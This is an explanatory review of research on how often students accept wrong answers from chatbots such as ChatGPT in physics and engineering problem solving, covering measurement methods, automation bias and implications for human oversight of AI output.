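# Do students check a chatbot's answers? Experiments on AI-assisted problem solving and what they show about human oversight

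## What counts as accepting a wrong answer, and what does human oversight require?

Many students now work through problem sets with a chatbot, a conversational program such as ChatGPT that is built on a large language model. Chatbots make mistakes, and researchers in education, psychology and computer science have tried to measure how often students accept those mistakes without checking. Their figures range from under 10% of the wrong answers to about 80%. This also matters outside schools, because many plans for keeping AI systems safe depend on human oversight, in which a person reviews AI output and can correct or reject it before it takes effect. Such a review does little good if the person doesn't notice the AI's mistakes.

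Suppose a student pastes a mechanics problem into a chatbot. A 2 kg cart rolling at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg cart and sticks to it, and the student has to find their speed after the collision. The chatbot's solution treats the initial kinetic energy of 9 joules as conserved, which gives about 2.45 metres per second. The algebra is correct, but carts that stick together lose kinetic energy. The collision conserves momentum, so the correct speed is 2 metres per second. The student copies 2.45 onto the answer sheet and hands it in.

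This example is invented, and a chatbot of late 2026 would be unlikely to get anything so easy wrong. But the behaviour is familiar. *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) quotes a student who had used that year's ChatGPT to work on physics problems: "I copied everything, I typed it in and that was it."

### Four outcomes and two rates

The chatbot's answer is either right or wrong, and the student either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table uses made-up numbers for a student who gets 100 answers from the chatbot, 80 of them right.

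| | Student accepts | Student rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is right | 76 (correct acceptance) | 4 (false rejection) | 80 |
| Chatbot is wrong | 12 (false acceptance) | 8 (correct rejection) | 20 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person judges to be right or adopts. Here it is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false rejection rate is the share of the AI's right answers that a person judges to be wrong or overrides, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The choice of denominator matters because the same 12 mistakes are only 12% of all the answers and about 14% of the answers the student accepted.

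The false acceptance rate means little without the false rejection rate, and vice versa. A student can get a false rejection rate of zero by accepting every answer, including the wrong ones. Rejecting every answer brings the false acceptance rate to zero, but then the student gains nothing from using the chatbot.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the detection of bad outputs as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell errors from correct answers from how readily that person raises the alarm. The standard measure of the first is d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of right answers doubted), where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The student in the table catches 40% of errors and doubts 5% of right answers, so her d′ is about 1.39. If she became warier but no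 better at physics, she could catch 80% of errors with the same d′, but she would also doubt 29% of right answers. Her false acceptance rate would fall from 60% to 20% with no gain in skill. An experimenter who puts students on their guard can therefore get a much lower false acceptance rate than one who doesn't, and only the share of right answers doubted would show that the students were warier rather than more skilled.

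Researchers also have to decide which act counts as accepting. They can ask students to rate an answer, look at what students hand in, or see whether students drop their own answer in favour of the chatbot's. These measures can give different results. A student who is short of time may hand in 2.45 while half suspecting that it is wrong, so she adopts the answer without believing it. Real chatbot solutions can also have the right method and the wrong number, and researchers have to decide which row of the table these belong in.

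The four outcomes also don't show why a student ended up with the wrong answer. She might have made the energy mistake without the chatbot. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice and found that researchers score this case differently. Ten of the studies used the traditional scoring, which counts a wrong final decision after wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had already chosen wrongly before seeing the advice. Another ten used a newer scheme that leaves such cases out and measures how many people who began with the right answer kept it after seeing wrong advice. The newer scheme is more informative about the AI's influence, but it needs an answer from before the advice, which a student who pastes the problem in straight away never gives.

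### Overreliance, heavy use and trust

Overreliance means following AI output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour, not a feeling or attitude. They distinguish it from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. The two can occur together or separately. A student who consults a chatbot fifty times a day and catches its errors is not overrelying on it, but a student who uses it once a term and copies a wrong answer is.

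Trust is an attitude, and people's behaviour does not follow it closely. As Raees and Papangelis point out, someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Someone else may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, whether or not they can spot its mistakes. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for counting the errors people accept.

Handing a task to a tool can be sensible, as it is with a calculator. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing speed at mental arithmetic is a smaller worry because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. They argue that chatbots are not highly reliable across the many subjects people use them for. That seems right in general, but reliability depends heavily on the problem, and on a routine exercise a current chatbot may come fairly close to a calculator's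 reliability.

Delegating a problem to a machine is sensible when the user has good reason to expect a right answer and would still have some chance of noticing a wrong one. Even a calculator gives a wrong answer if the user mistypes, and nothing in the display marks it as wrong. Researchers need wrong answers to distinguish sensible delegation from blind acceptance, because the two look the same on a single problem that the machine gets right. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) programmed an onscreen calculator to show college students false results on certain problems, in one study by adding 15% to the answer. They then recorded whether the students voiced suspicion, overrode the result or redid the calculation.

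### What oversight asks of a person

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce risk. They say that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A person checking a single answer therefore needs to notice that something may be wrong, be able to confirm it, and act on it.

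The example of the two carts shows how each of these can fail. Noticing the error is hard because 2.45 metres per second is a plausible speed, slower than the first cart and faster than the second. Establishing the error requires verification, meaning any act that tests the answer independently, such as solving the problem again, checking a source or substituting the result back. Here a student can compare the momentum before and after the collision, which is 6 kilogram-metres per second before but would be 7.35 after if the joined carts moved at 2.45 metres per second. A student who doesn't know that momentum is the quantity to check may suspect the answer but can't test it without opening a textbook. Acting means crossing out a finished solution and starting over, which a student who is tired or has more problems to do may not want to do.

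*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to keep paying attention) and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to prevent the harm. A student has the causal power, since she is free to reject any answer. When she accepts a wrong one, the cause must lie in her knowledge, her attention or her motives. This makes students useful subjects for studying how people detect errors, because they don't face the broken stop buttons and ignored objections that can defeat an overseer in a workplace.

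The comparison has limits. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a role that an organisation must assign to people and train them for. Nobody has appointed the student to oversee anything, and she loses a few marks for a wrong answer. But people appointed to oversee a system may still miss its errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned in 2025 that just including a human is unlikely to prevent a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

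### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the chatbot

One source of this problem is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight relative to other evidence or one's own judgement. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied it in cockpit simulations in the 1990s, and the term already appeared in the subtitle of their 1996 paper, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*.

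The main figures come from 80 undergraduates described in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA. They flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these wrong recommendations an average of 3.92 times (about 65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

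The students followed the aid's errors even though they underrated it, guessing that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Blind faith therefore doesn't explain their mistakes very well. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. But the aid itself was right on 88, so the students added almost nothing as a check on it.

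Aviation Today (2000) reported on a related experiment in which virtually all the professional pilots shut down an engine during simulated flights in response to a false fire warning, although they could have checked five other indicators of a fire. Afterwards the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they knew how to catch the error but did not do it. In a study of pilots in highly automated cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that those who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply also be the ones who feel responsible. Some pilots remembered seeing confirming cues that had never appeared.

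Researchers now study the same bias in doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of physicians working with AI, describes a scale that runs from clinicians who form hypotheses first and verify any disagreement with the AI to clinicians who anchor on its output and defer to it.

### How researchers measure it

Skitka could calculate exact error rates because the experimenters chose in advance where the aid would fail. That control makes the experiments less realistic. Researchers recruited novices for 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and used a simulated AI instead of a working one in seven. Researchers who study students and chatbots have used six main designs.

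- In free problem solving, students get a chatbot and some problems and do as they like, which shows natural behaviour from question to final answer, but the errors fall wherever the chatbot happens to make them and no two students face quite the same ones.
- Researchers who hand out finished solutions for judging can show everyone the same errors and calculate both rates, though the request to judge already tells students that something may be wrong.
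- Asking students to report errors while they learn from a chatbot reveals whether they notice mistakes with their minds on something else, but a missing report may come from a student who noticed and didn't bother.
- A controlled-accuracy experiment, in which the researchers decide on which items the advice is right or wrong, isolates the effect of a wrong answer, usually with scripted advice and often with far more errors than a current chatbot would make.
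- Field trials with a later unaided test measure how well students solve problems once the chatbot is gone, and leave open which wrong answers they accepted along the way.
- Surveys and chat logs cover ordinary coursework on a large scale, but a survey records only what students say they do, and a log has no trace of a check made on paper.

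## What happened when physics students solved problems with ChatGPT?

In 2023, Krupp and colleagues studied free problem solving, the design closest to ordinary homework, with students from two German universities. They gave 27 students access to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 turbo, and gave 12 others a search engine. Just over half of the students studied physics, and the rest studied other technical subjects. The study is small and the model is long out of date, but the researchers followed students from the first prompt to the final answer and recorded their opinions of the chatbot's replies along the way.

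All the students first took a 17-question multiple-choice physics test without help. The ChatGPT group averaged 9.2 and the search group 8.2, not a significant difference. Both groups then had 30 minutes to solve four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The problems needed only school physics, but the researchers had picked ones that ChatGPT could not solve directly and whose solutions they could not find with the search engine. Both tools could still give useful hints. The researchers added a scale to the ChatGPT window so students could rate each reply good, neutral or bad. Two physicists later judged whether the replies were correct.

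*Challenges and Opportunities of Moderating Usage of Large Language Models in Education* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) presents two similar problems for a later experiment. In one, a car rolls down a slope and has to get round a vertical loop without falling off. Its brakes are stuck and slow it by 0.1 m/s² all the way. The student has to find the minimum starting height h.

If the loop has radius r, the car needs v² = gr at the top to stay on the track. It travels 5r before the loop and πr around half of it, a total of 8.14r. Conservation of energy per unit mass then gives gh = 2gr + ½gr + 0.1 × 8.14r. With g = 10 m/s², h is about 2.58r. A solver who forgets the brakes gets 2.5r, which is only 3% too low. It is also the standard textbook result for a loop without friction, so a student who half remembers the textbook might take the match as confirmation. To catch the mistake, she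 has to notice that the solution leaves out the brakes.

### Low scores and borrowed answers

Both groups did badly. The ChatGPT users averaged 1.04 points out of 12 and the search users 1.83, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Twelve of the 27 ChatGPT users scored zero. Nearly all the points in both groups came from two of the four problems, so the other two are almost no help in comparing how useful the tools were.

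Krupp and colleagues also looked at where the final answers came from. In 62% of cases, the student's answer also appeared in her ChatGPT log, and the researchers counted it as extracted from ChatGPT. Another 28% were the students' own answers, 9% of the questions were left blank, and 1% were guesses. If the graders gave only whole points, at least 39 of the roughly 67 extracted answers must have earned nothing, because the whole group earned only about 28 points.

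The students handed in many wrong answers, but they didn't necessarily believe them, since a wrong answer was scored no worse than a blank one. The log also doesn't show whether a student copied ChatGPT's result or worked it out on paper and then saw that ChatGPT's answer matched.

### How many wrong replies did the students accept?

The ratings are a closer measure of what students believed. Students rated 165 of ChatGPT's 272 replies, marking 47% of those good, 29% neutral and 24% bad. The physicists judged only about 22% of the replies correct. Krupp and colleagues count a good rating as acceptance and report a false acceptance rate (their "false positive rate") of 57%. Students rated 91% of the correct replies good.

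These figures can't all describe the same set of replies. Students rated 47% of all replies as good, but if they had rated 57% of the wrong replies and 91% of the right ones as good, the overall share would be at least 57%. With 22% of replies correct, it would be about 64%.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers left out the neutral ratings when they calculated the two rates. The paper does not say so, but the numbers fit almost exactly if they did. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages and assume that the physicists' 22% also holds for the replies that students rated.

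| | Student: good | Student: neutral | Student: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists: correct | 30 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Physicists: wrong | 48 | 45 | 36 | 129 |
| Total | 78 | 48 | 39 | 165 |

If neutral ratings are excluded, students accepted 48 of 84 wrong replies (57%) and 30 of 33 correct ones (91%). If neutral ratings count as not accepting, students accepted 48 of 129 wrong replies, or about 37%. That seems the fairer reading, since a student who clicks "neutral" has not endorsed the reply, though she hasn't rejected it either and may have gone on to use it. If students in fact accepted every wrong reply they rated neutral, the rate would be 72%.

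The paper's abstract gives another version, that students wrongly believed nearly half of the solutions were correct. That figure appears to be the 47% of replies they rated good, but some of those replies were correct. On the reconstructed counts, incorrect replies that students rated good made up 29% of all rated replies. The version published in 2024 repeats all of these figures without reconciling them. Nobody knows what the students thought of the 107 replies they didn't rate.

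The same counts show that the students had some ability to tell good replies from bad. Among the replies they rated good or bad, they caught 43% of the errors and doubted 9% of the correct answers. This gives a d′ of about 1.2, though the estimate is rough because it rests on only 33 correct replies. The students greatly overrated ChatGPT, which was right about a fifth of the time, but they didn't think it was always right. When asked afterwards how correct its answers were on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave it 58 on average, about the same as the search group gave the search engine.

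### Pasting the question

Krupp and colleagues treat copying and pasting as a sign of limited reflection. They report that students pasted the problem in unchanged in 42% of cases with ChatGPT and 4% with the search engine. The 42% does not match their counts. They list 84 uses of copy and paste, 37 of preprocessing (such as splitting up the question or asking for a formula), 36 of postprocessing (such as asking for an explanation or correcting a mistake) and 16 of transformation (such as translating the text). Copy and paste makes up 49% of those 173 uses, or 31% of all 272 prompts. The share would be 42% if the total were about 200. The paper's chart of the strategies includes a "no answer" category that could make up the difference, but the researchers give no number for it, and they don't explain the mismatch in the published version either.

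On any of these counts, pasting was clearly much more common with ChatGPT than with search, where users did it only three times in 92 queries. This may not be a sign of carelessness. Pasting is the obvious way to tell a chatbot what the problem is, while a whole paragraph of physics makes a poor search query. A student can also paste the problem and then check the reply line by line.

Interviews of a few minutes each with 20 of the ChatGPT users give a better idea of what the students were thinking. One had pasted in a question to see how ChatGPT would handle it, and another because they didn't know how to start. Some students checked the answers and found contradictions, or noticed that ChatGPT had assumed things not in the problem. Those who knew something about language models were especially alert to weak physics. Other students were impressed by how thorough the answers looked. Reliance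 on ChatGPT could also change within the same student, as with one who described starting out motivated and then leaving more of the work to ChatGPT as time ran out.

ChatGPT users who knew more physics, as measured by the first test, also tended to do better on the Olympiad problems, but their own estimates of their physics knowledge did not predict their scores.

### Was the search engine really better?

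The researchers recruited the two groups separately and did not assign students to them at random. All 27 ChatGPT users took part in person, but 9 of the 12 search users took part online. The researchers suspect that people working online put in less effort, in which case the real gap would be larger. But a student at home could also have looked for help elsewhere, which would make it smaller. The ChatGPT group included a larger share of physics students, who did better on the first test. That should have favoured the ChatGPT group, so its lower scores are a little more convincing.

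The choice of problems matters more, because the researchers made sure neither tool could supply the solution. When a search engine can't find a solution, it returns pages about related physics, whereas ChatGPT returned a finished solution that was usually wrong. The study is therefore a reasonable stress test of whether students notice errors, but a poor guide to which tool is more useful for ordinary homework.

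In a follow-up, the team randomly assigned 40 participants to four groups. They worked online on two problems, with ten minutes for each. Twelve had a search engine and eight had plain ChatGPT, again with GPT-3.5 turbo. The other 20 used altered chatbots that gave either three competing answers or only hints. The search users again scored higher than the plain ChatGPT users, averaging 2.5 points out of 8 compared with 1.6. However, the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant, and a group of eight is too small to support a firm conclusion.

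The difference in how people used the tools also shrank. In the first study, searching for the original problem online did not count as copying and pasting. In the follow-up, Krupp and colleagues put both into one category of unreflected use, which covered 28% of search queries and 47% of prompts to plain ChatGPT (7 of 15). So some of the gap in the first study probably came from how the researchers sorted the queries.

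Participants rated 80% of plain ChatGPT's replies positively, compared with 44% for the chatbot that gave three answers. The researchers suggest that the higher figure could indicate less reflection, since both chatbots used the same model. But they don't report how many replies were correct, so the 80% doesn't measure how often students accepted wrong answers. The three-answer chatbot also got its second and third answers by telling the model that its previous answer was wrong and asking for a different approach. If the first answer was right, the other two probably weren't, and students would be right to rate the chatbot's replies lower.

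A larger experiment outside physics helps explain how the search engine might have affected the results. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, a randomised experiment from 2023, people researched and compared products with either a traditional search engine or one based on a language model. Those with the language model finished faster, and their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when its information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. The physics results fit this pattern well, because Krupp and colleagues had chosen problems that their chatbot would mostly get wrong.

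A search engine also leaves more of the work to the user, who has to open several pages and put the answer together. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes an experiment by Stadler and colleagues in which 91 German university students researched a question with either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT group reported less mental effort but produced weaker arguments. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) summarises seven experiments with 10,462 participants, which support the idea that people learn more shallowly from a chatbot's synthesis than from web links, even when the core facts are the same. In one of them, according to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 evaluators rated written advice as less helpful and less trustworthy if its writers had used a chatbot, even though the evaluators did not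 know where the advice came from. These studies did not measure error detection directly, but someone who compares several pages has more chances to notice a disagreement than someone who reads one finished answer.

### Results with later models

In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied 315 conversations from autumn 2023 in which students at an American university used GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, during short quizzes in physics, mathematics and other subjects. The chatbot made an error in 56 of the conversations, and students followed its advice in 30 of those (54%). Only 13 of the 30 ended in a wrong quiz answer, partly because the researchers counted any error in the conversation, even if it was irrelevant to the quiz question. Students followed correct and relevant advice only slightly more often, in 62% of cases. In 46 conversations, a student ignored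 good advice and then got the question wrong, so distrust was associated with more wrong answers in these quizzes than overreliance was.

*Help or Hype?* (Mirza and Rebello, 2025) gives a more favourable picture. It studied 49 students in an introductory physics course at an American community college between autumn 2024 and spring 2025. The students first solved a problem alone, as part of a graded assessment. They then got a nearly identical problem and could use ChatGPT to understand it, but were not allowed to paste in the question and have ChatGPT solve it.

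In the first problem, a student on a platform throws a firecracker horizontally at 10 m/s. A wind gives it a constant horizontal acceleration of 7 m/s², and it lands directly below the thrower, so the wind must blow against the throw. Its horizontal displacement returns to zero when 10t − 3.5t² = 0, so it falls for about 2.86 seconds, from a height of about 40 metres. The second problem changes only the launch angle.

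The paper's results are weaker than its conclusion that most students who used ChatGPT benefited from it. Of the 39 students who used ChatGPT, 14 (36%) improved from the first problem to the second, and the group's average rose by 0.43 points. Of the ten who chose not to use it, two improved, and their average fell by 1.8 points. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

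The students also chose whether to use ChatGPT, and many who declined said they were confident they understood the problem. Five of the ten had scored at least 87% on the first problem, so their scores could fall much further than they could rise. The ChatGPT users may also have improved partly because they had just tried almost the same problem.

Still, ChatGPT clearly did not hurt these students' performance as it seemed to in the German study, and the task explains much of the difference. The Germans had four Olympiad problems chosen to make the chatbot fail, while the Americans had one kinematics problem adapted from a traditional type, though it involved constant horizontal acceleration, which their course had not yet covered. The Americans had also attempted a nearly identical problem themselves, so they could compare ChatGPT's reply with their own work. Because they were not allowed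 to paste the problem into ChatGPT, they had to put it into their own words. The comparison groups also differed, since the Germans without ChatGPT had a search engine and the Americans without it did not.

The model probably matters too, although Mirza and Rebello did not record which version of ChatGPT the students used. By late 2024 the free and paid versions were well ahead of GPT-3.5 turbo. Language models no longer consistently fail even Olympiad problems, as *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) found when it compared two models from 2024 with human contestants. A repeat of the German study with its original problems would now produce far fewer wrong replies. The 22% of correct replies reflects one old model's performance on four hard problems, but *Help or Hype?* does not measure how readily students accept a wrong reply.

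In one suggestive case, the student whose score fell furthest had solved the first problem correctly without help. On the second, this student asked ChatGPT for the first step, described the wind's "horizontal acceleration of 7 m/s^2" without saying that 7 was only its magnitude, and scored eight points lower. Mirza and Rebello report that ChatGPT's replies to students who lost points often had the acceleration in the wrong direction. They do not say whether that happened here, but a student could catch this error from the problem itself, because a firecracker with the wind behind it would never come back to land below the thrower.

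## Do students find errors when they are asked to look for them?

The students in the physics studies were solving problems and could decide how much to check the chatbot's replies. Other researchers have explicitly asked participants to check for errors. In one study, students caught about nine in ten errors when they judged finished solutions, but in another, learners reported only about one in seven of the errors a chatbot made while teaching them.

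### Judging finished solutions

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, tested 38 engineering students at one university. They first looked for questions that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, got wrong. They took 46 questions from two standard multiple-choice tests of basic concepts, one in mechanics and one in electricity and magnetism, and gave the model a screenshot of each question 100 times. The model chose the right option in 76% of the mechanics trials and 57% of the electricity and magnetism trials. It had to answer with only a letter and no working, which probably lowered its scores compared with normal use. On two mechanics questions it picked the same wrong option all 100 times, so a student who checked by asking again would have got the same wrong answer.

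In an online survey, Deutsch and Oca then showed the students four of the questions, each with GPT-5.1's answer and a brief rationale. Students had to decide whether each solution was correct and rate their confidence. All of them had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism, and they were told not to use AI tools.

| Question | GPT-5.1's answer | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
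|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | right | 26 | 12 |

Students were more likely to reject a right solution than to accept a wrong one. Each of the 38 students judged two wrong solutions, and they accepted the wrong solution in six of those 76 judgments, a false acceptance rate of 7.9%. They rejected right solutions in 16 of 76 judgments, a false rejection rate of 21.1%.

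The sentence in Deutsch and Oca's results section that gives the two rates wrongly describes students as less accurate at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. The counts show the opposite, and their discussion section reports this correctly. They also conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" such errors, which is hard to reconcile with the students in their study catching 92% of them.

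The students succeeded partly because they were wary, calling 86 of the 152 solutions wrong when only 76 were. But they were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 2.2, compared with about 1.2 for the German physics students who rated ChatGPT's replies. If they had kept that d′ but doubted only 9% of right answers, as the German students did, they would have caught about 81% of the errors and accepted 19%, still far below the German students' 57%. The questions probably explain the rest of the difference. The German students had Olympiad problems that need several steps of calculation, while a student who knows the basic concepts can answer a concept-test item in a minute or two and compare the result with the solution given.

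Students who don't know the concepts can also reject correct answers. Twelve of the 16 false rejections came from one question on electricity and magnetism. Some of those students had probably got the question wrong themselves and then marked GPT-5.1 down because its answer differed from theirs.

Students who used AI more often scored lower (ρ = −0.364, p = 0.025, where ρ is a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1). Deutsch and Oca describe this as poorer detection of the model's errors. But students were scored on how many of four solutions they judged correctly, and 16 of their 22 mistakes were about solutions that were right. At most six of the 38 students accepted any wrong solution, too few to show that frequent users miss more errors. Weaker students may also use AI more, which could help explain the correlation. Students who thought they were good at spotting AI errors tended to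 score lower too, but that correlation was not statistically significant (ρ = −0.301, p = 0.066).

The 7.9% is based on only two wrong solutions, and a third might have changed it a lot. Results can differ widely between questions, as 11% of students rejected one of the two right solutions and 32% rejected the other. The students had also volunteered for a survey that asked how well they could detect AI errors, so they had good reason to expect some, and half of the solutions they saw were wrong.

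Exams give students a stronger reason to look. *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) describes two midterm exams that included solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, given to 24 students on a course about stress and strain in materials. Each exam had two ordinary problems and two AI solutions, and students didn't know how good the solutions were. They had to find any errors, explain the correct reasoning and give the right approach. They averaged 21.15 points out of 25 on the AI solutions and 19.1 on the ordinary problems. The exception was a solution about stress concentration that Rape judged fundamentally flawed. Students averaged 18 points on it, while classmates given an ordinary problem on the same topic averaged 21.25.

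These marks measure reasoning, not detection rates, and it isn't always clear what counted as an error. Rape asked Claude to write solutions with deliberate mistakes and to list them. In one example, where two rods AB and CD hold up a beam, the list includes the moment equation −aF_CD + 2aP − 4aF_AB = 0 and gives the correct version as aF_CD − 2aP + 4aF_AB = 0. These are the same equation with every sign reversed, so they give the same forces. The solution does contain real mistakes, such as using d² for the area of a round rod, but an instructor who graded from the list would wrongly mark down a student who left the equation unchanged.

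Dang and Nguyen's *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* may be a counterexample. In graded coursework, 211 second-year econometrics students at a British business school had to identify false information in answers from ChatGPT-3.5. Dang and Nguyen write in one place that 20% of the students failed and in another that only 20% succeeded. They told some of the students the second version in a later survey, so it is a little more likely to be correct, but neither is reliable. If most of the students did fail, one reason may be that picking out a specific error is harder than answering yes or no.

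### Judging answers to problems that students can't solve

Most of Deutsch and Oca's students could probably have answered the questions themselves. An older study shows what happens when students are less able to do so. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) surveyed about 100 physics students at the University of Göttingen in February 2023. The students rated four answers to each of three questions, on rolling motion, waves and fluids. The survey presented all the answers as ChatGPT's, but the researchers had written one of the four answers to each question. Their answers were correct, while ChatGPT's were all wrong, incomplete or misleading.

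The rolling question was easy for most of the students, who had seen it and its solution a few weeks earlier. They rated the correct answer 4.03 for scientific accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The average across all four answers was 2.59, so the three faulty ones must have averaged about 2.1. By the same calculation, the faulty answers averaged about 3.6 for language quality, so the students could see that an answer was well written and still reject its physics. On the rolling and wave questions, students who expected to do well in an exam distinguished more clearly between the correct answer and the faulty ones.

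The fluids question was new to most of the students. When someone stirs a glass of water with scraps of paper at the bottom, the scraps gather in the middle of the bottom rather than at the edge. This happens because friction with the glass slows the water at the bottom, and the pressure that keeps the faster water above it moving in a circle pushes the slower water inwards, along with the paper. One of ChatGPT's answers attributed the effect to buoyancy and a "natural balancing of the currents". Students rated it almost as accurate as the correct answer. The study's abstract describes the two as equally well rated, but the results show a small, statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). On this question, students who expected to do well were no better than the others at telling the correct answer from the faulty ones.

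Students also tended to rate answers as more accurate when they thought the answers were well written, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.60. Dahlkemper and colleagues take this as a sign that good language makes the science look better. But students may also have rated the writing higher because an explanation that makes sense is easier to read.

Models have improved greatly since then, but a polished solution can still persuade students. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) asked 24 groups of students in an introductory lab course to evaluate a solution by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The problem was hard. It involved a small sphere rolling inside a spinning bowl and asked for a plot of the sphere's height. The model set up most of the physics but skipped the numerical integration needed for the plot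 and gave only a qualitative description.

Fifteen of the groups had first solved a simpler rolling problem without AI. Many of them gave the solution high scores, largely because it looked polished and organised, and there was no clear evidence that they had checked the physics. Several others criticised the solution because of their own misconceptions. The remaining nine groups had first critiqued an AI solution to the simpler problem, using 15 guiding questions. They were more likely to identify real weaknesses, such as the missing integration or an undefined symbol.

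Borse and colleagues don't report how many groups fell into each pattern. The high scores were also close to those of the experts, who gave the same solution four or five out of five in every category. But it worried the researchers that many groups had reached their scores without checking anything.

However, students who struggle with a problem can still reject an answer to it. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) studied 20 trainee physics teachers in Uruguay. Before the researchers mentioned AI, each trainee wrote down three things to look for in a classmate's solution, such as correct mathematics, a sound diagram or a result that made physical sense. The trainees then worked in small groups for about 75 minutes on a problem about the electric field near a uniformly charged rod. Twelve of them got no consistent result, mostly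 because they couldn't set up or evaluate the integrals.

Each trainee then gave the problem to ChatGPT or Gemini and read the reply once. All 20 replies were correct, but nobody accepted one outright. Sixteen trainees leaned towards accepting but wanted to check something first, and four did not accept. Trainees who had solved at least part of the problem looked at signs, units and the logic of the steps, and some compared the reply with their own work. Those who hadn't solved it mostly hesitated to accept the reply because they couldn't follow the mathematics. One wrote, "Since I do not understand the integration steps, I cannot accept the solution".

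A student in that position can still test the answer in some ways. At a distance d from one end of the rod, measured at right angles to it, the field component pointing away from the rod is kQ/(d√(d² + L²)), where Q is the total charge, L is the rod's length and k is Coulomb's constant. When d is much larger than L, this should become kQ/d², the field of a point charge, because the rod is practically a point from that far away, and it does. A formula that fails this test is wrong, even if its integrals look convincing, and a student can apply the test without calculus.

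Because every reply was correct, the study can't show how many errors the trainees would have caught. The middle option was also easy to choose, especially for people who had just written down how to judge a solution. Suárez and González asked only for a first judgement, so some trainees might never have made the checks they wanted to make.

### Reporting errors while learning

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested a setting closer to private study. They built an introductory statistics chatbot in an online learning environment and programmed it to make certain factual errors about the topic. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and used the chatbot as they liked. They also had an online textbook and a search engine. They could report problems with a button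 under each reply, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports. The main figures appear in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), a press release from Li's university.

On average, participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66%. Li and colleagues describe the setting as quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the errors.

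Participants often checked a reply only when it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. This saves effort for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may not know enough to notice an error. Other participants assumed the chatbot knew better than they did.

According to Stevens News, non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. But practice scores fell furthest among women and among people who knew less about the subject beforehand. So the people who reported the fewest errors were not necessarily the ones the errors hurt most. The finding about experience also seems at odds with Deutsch and Oca's, where frequent users of AI did worse. But the two studies measured different things, and neither is good evidence for a general rule about experienced users.

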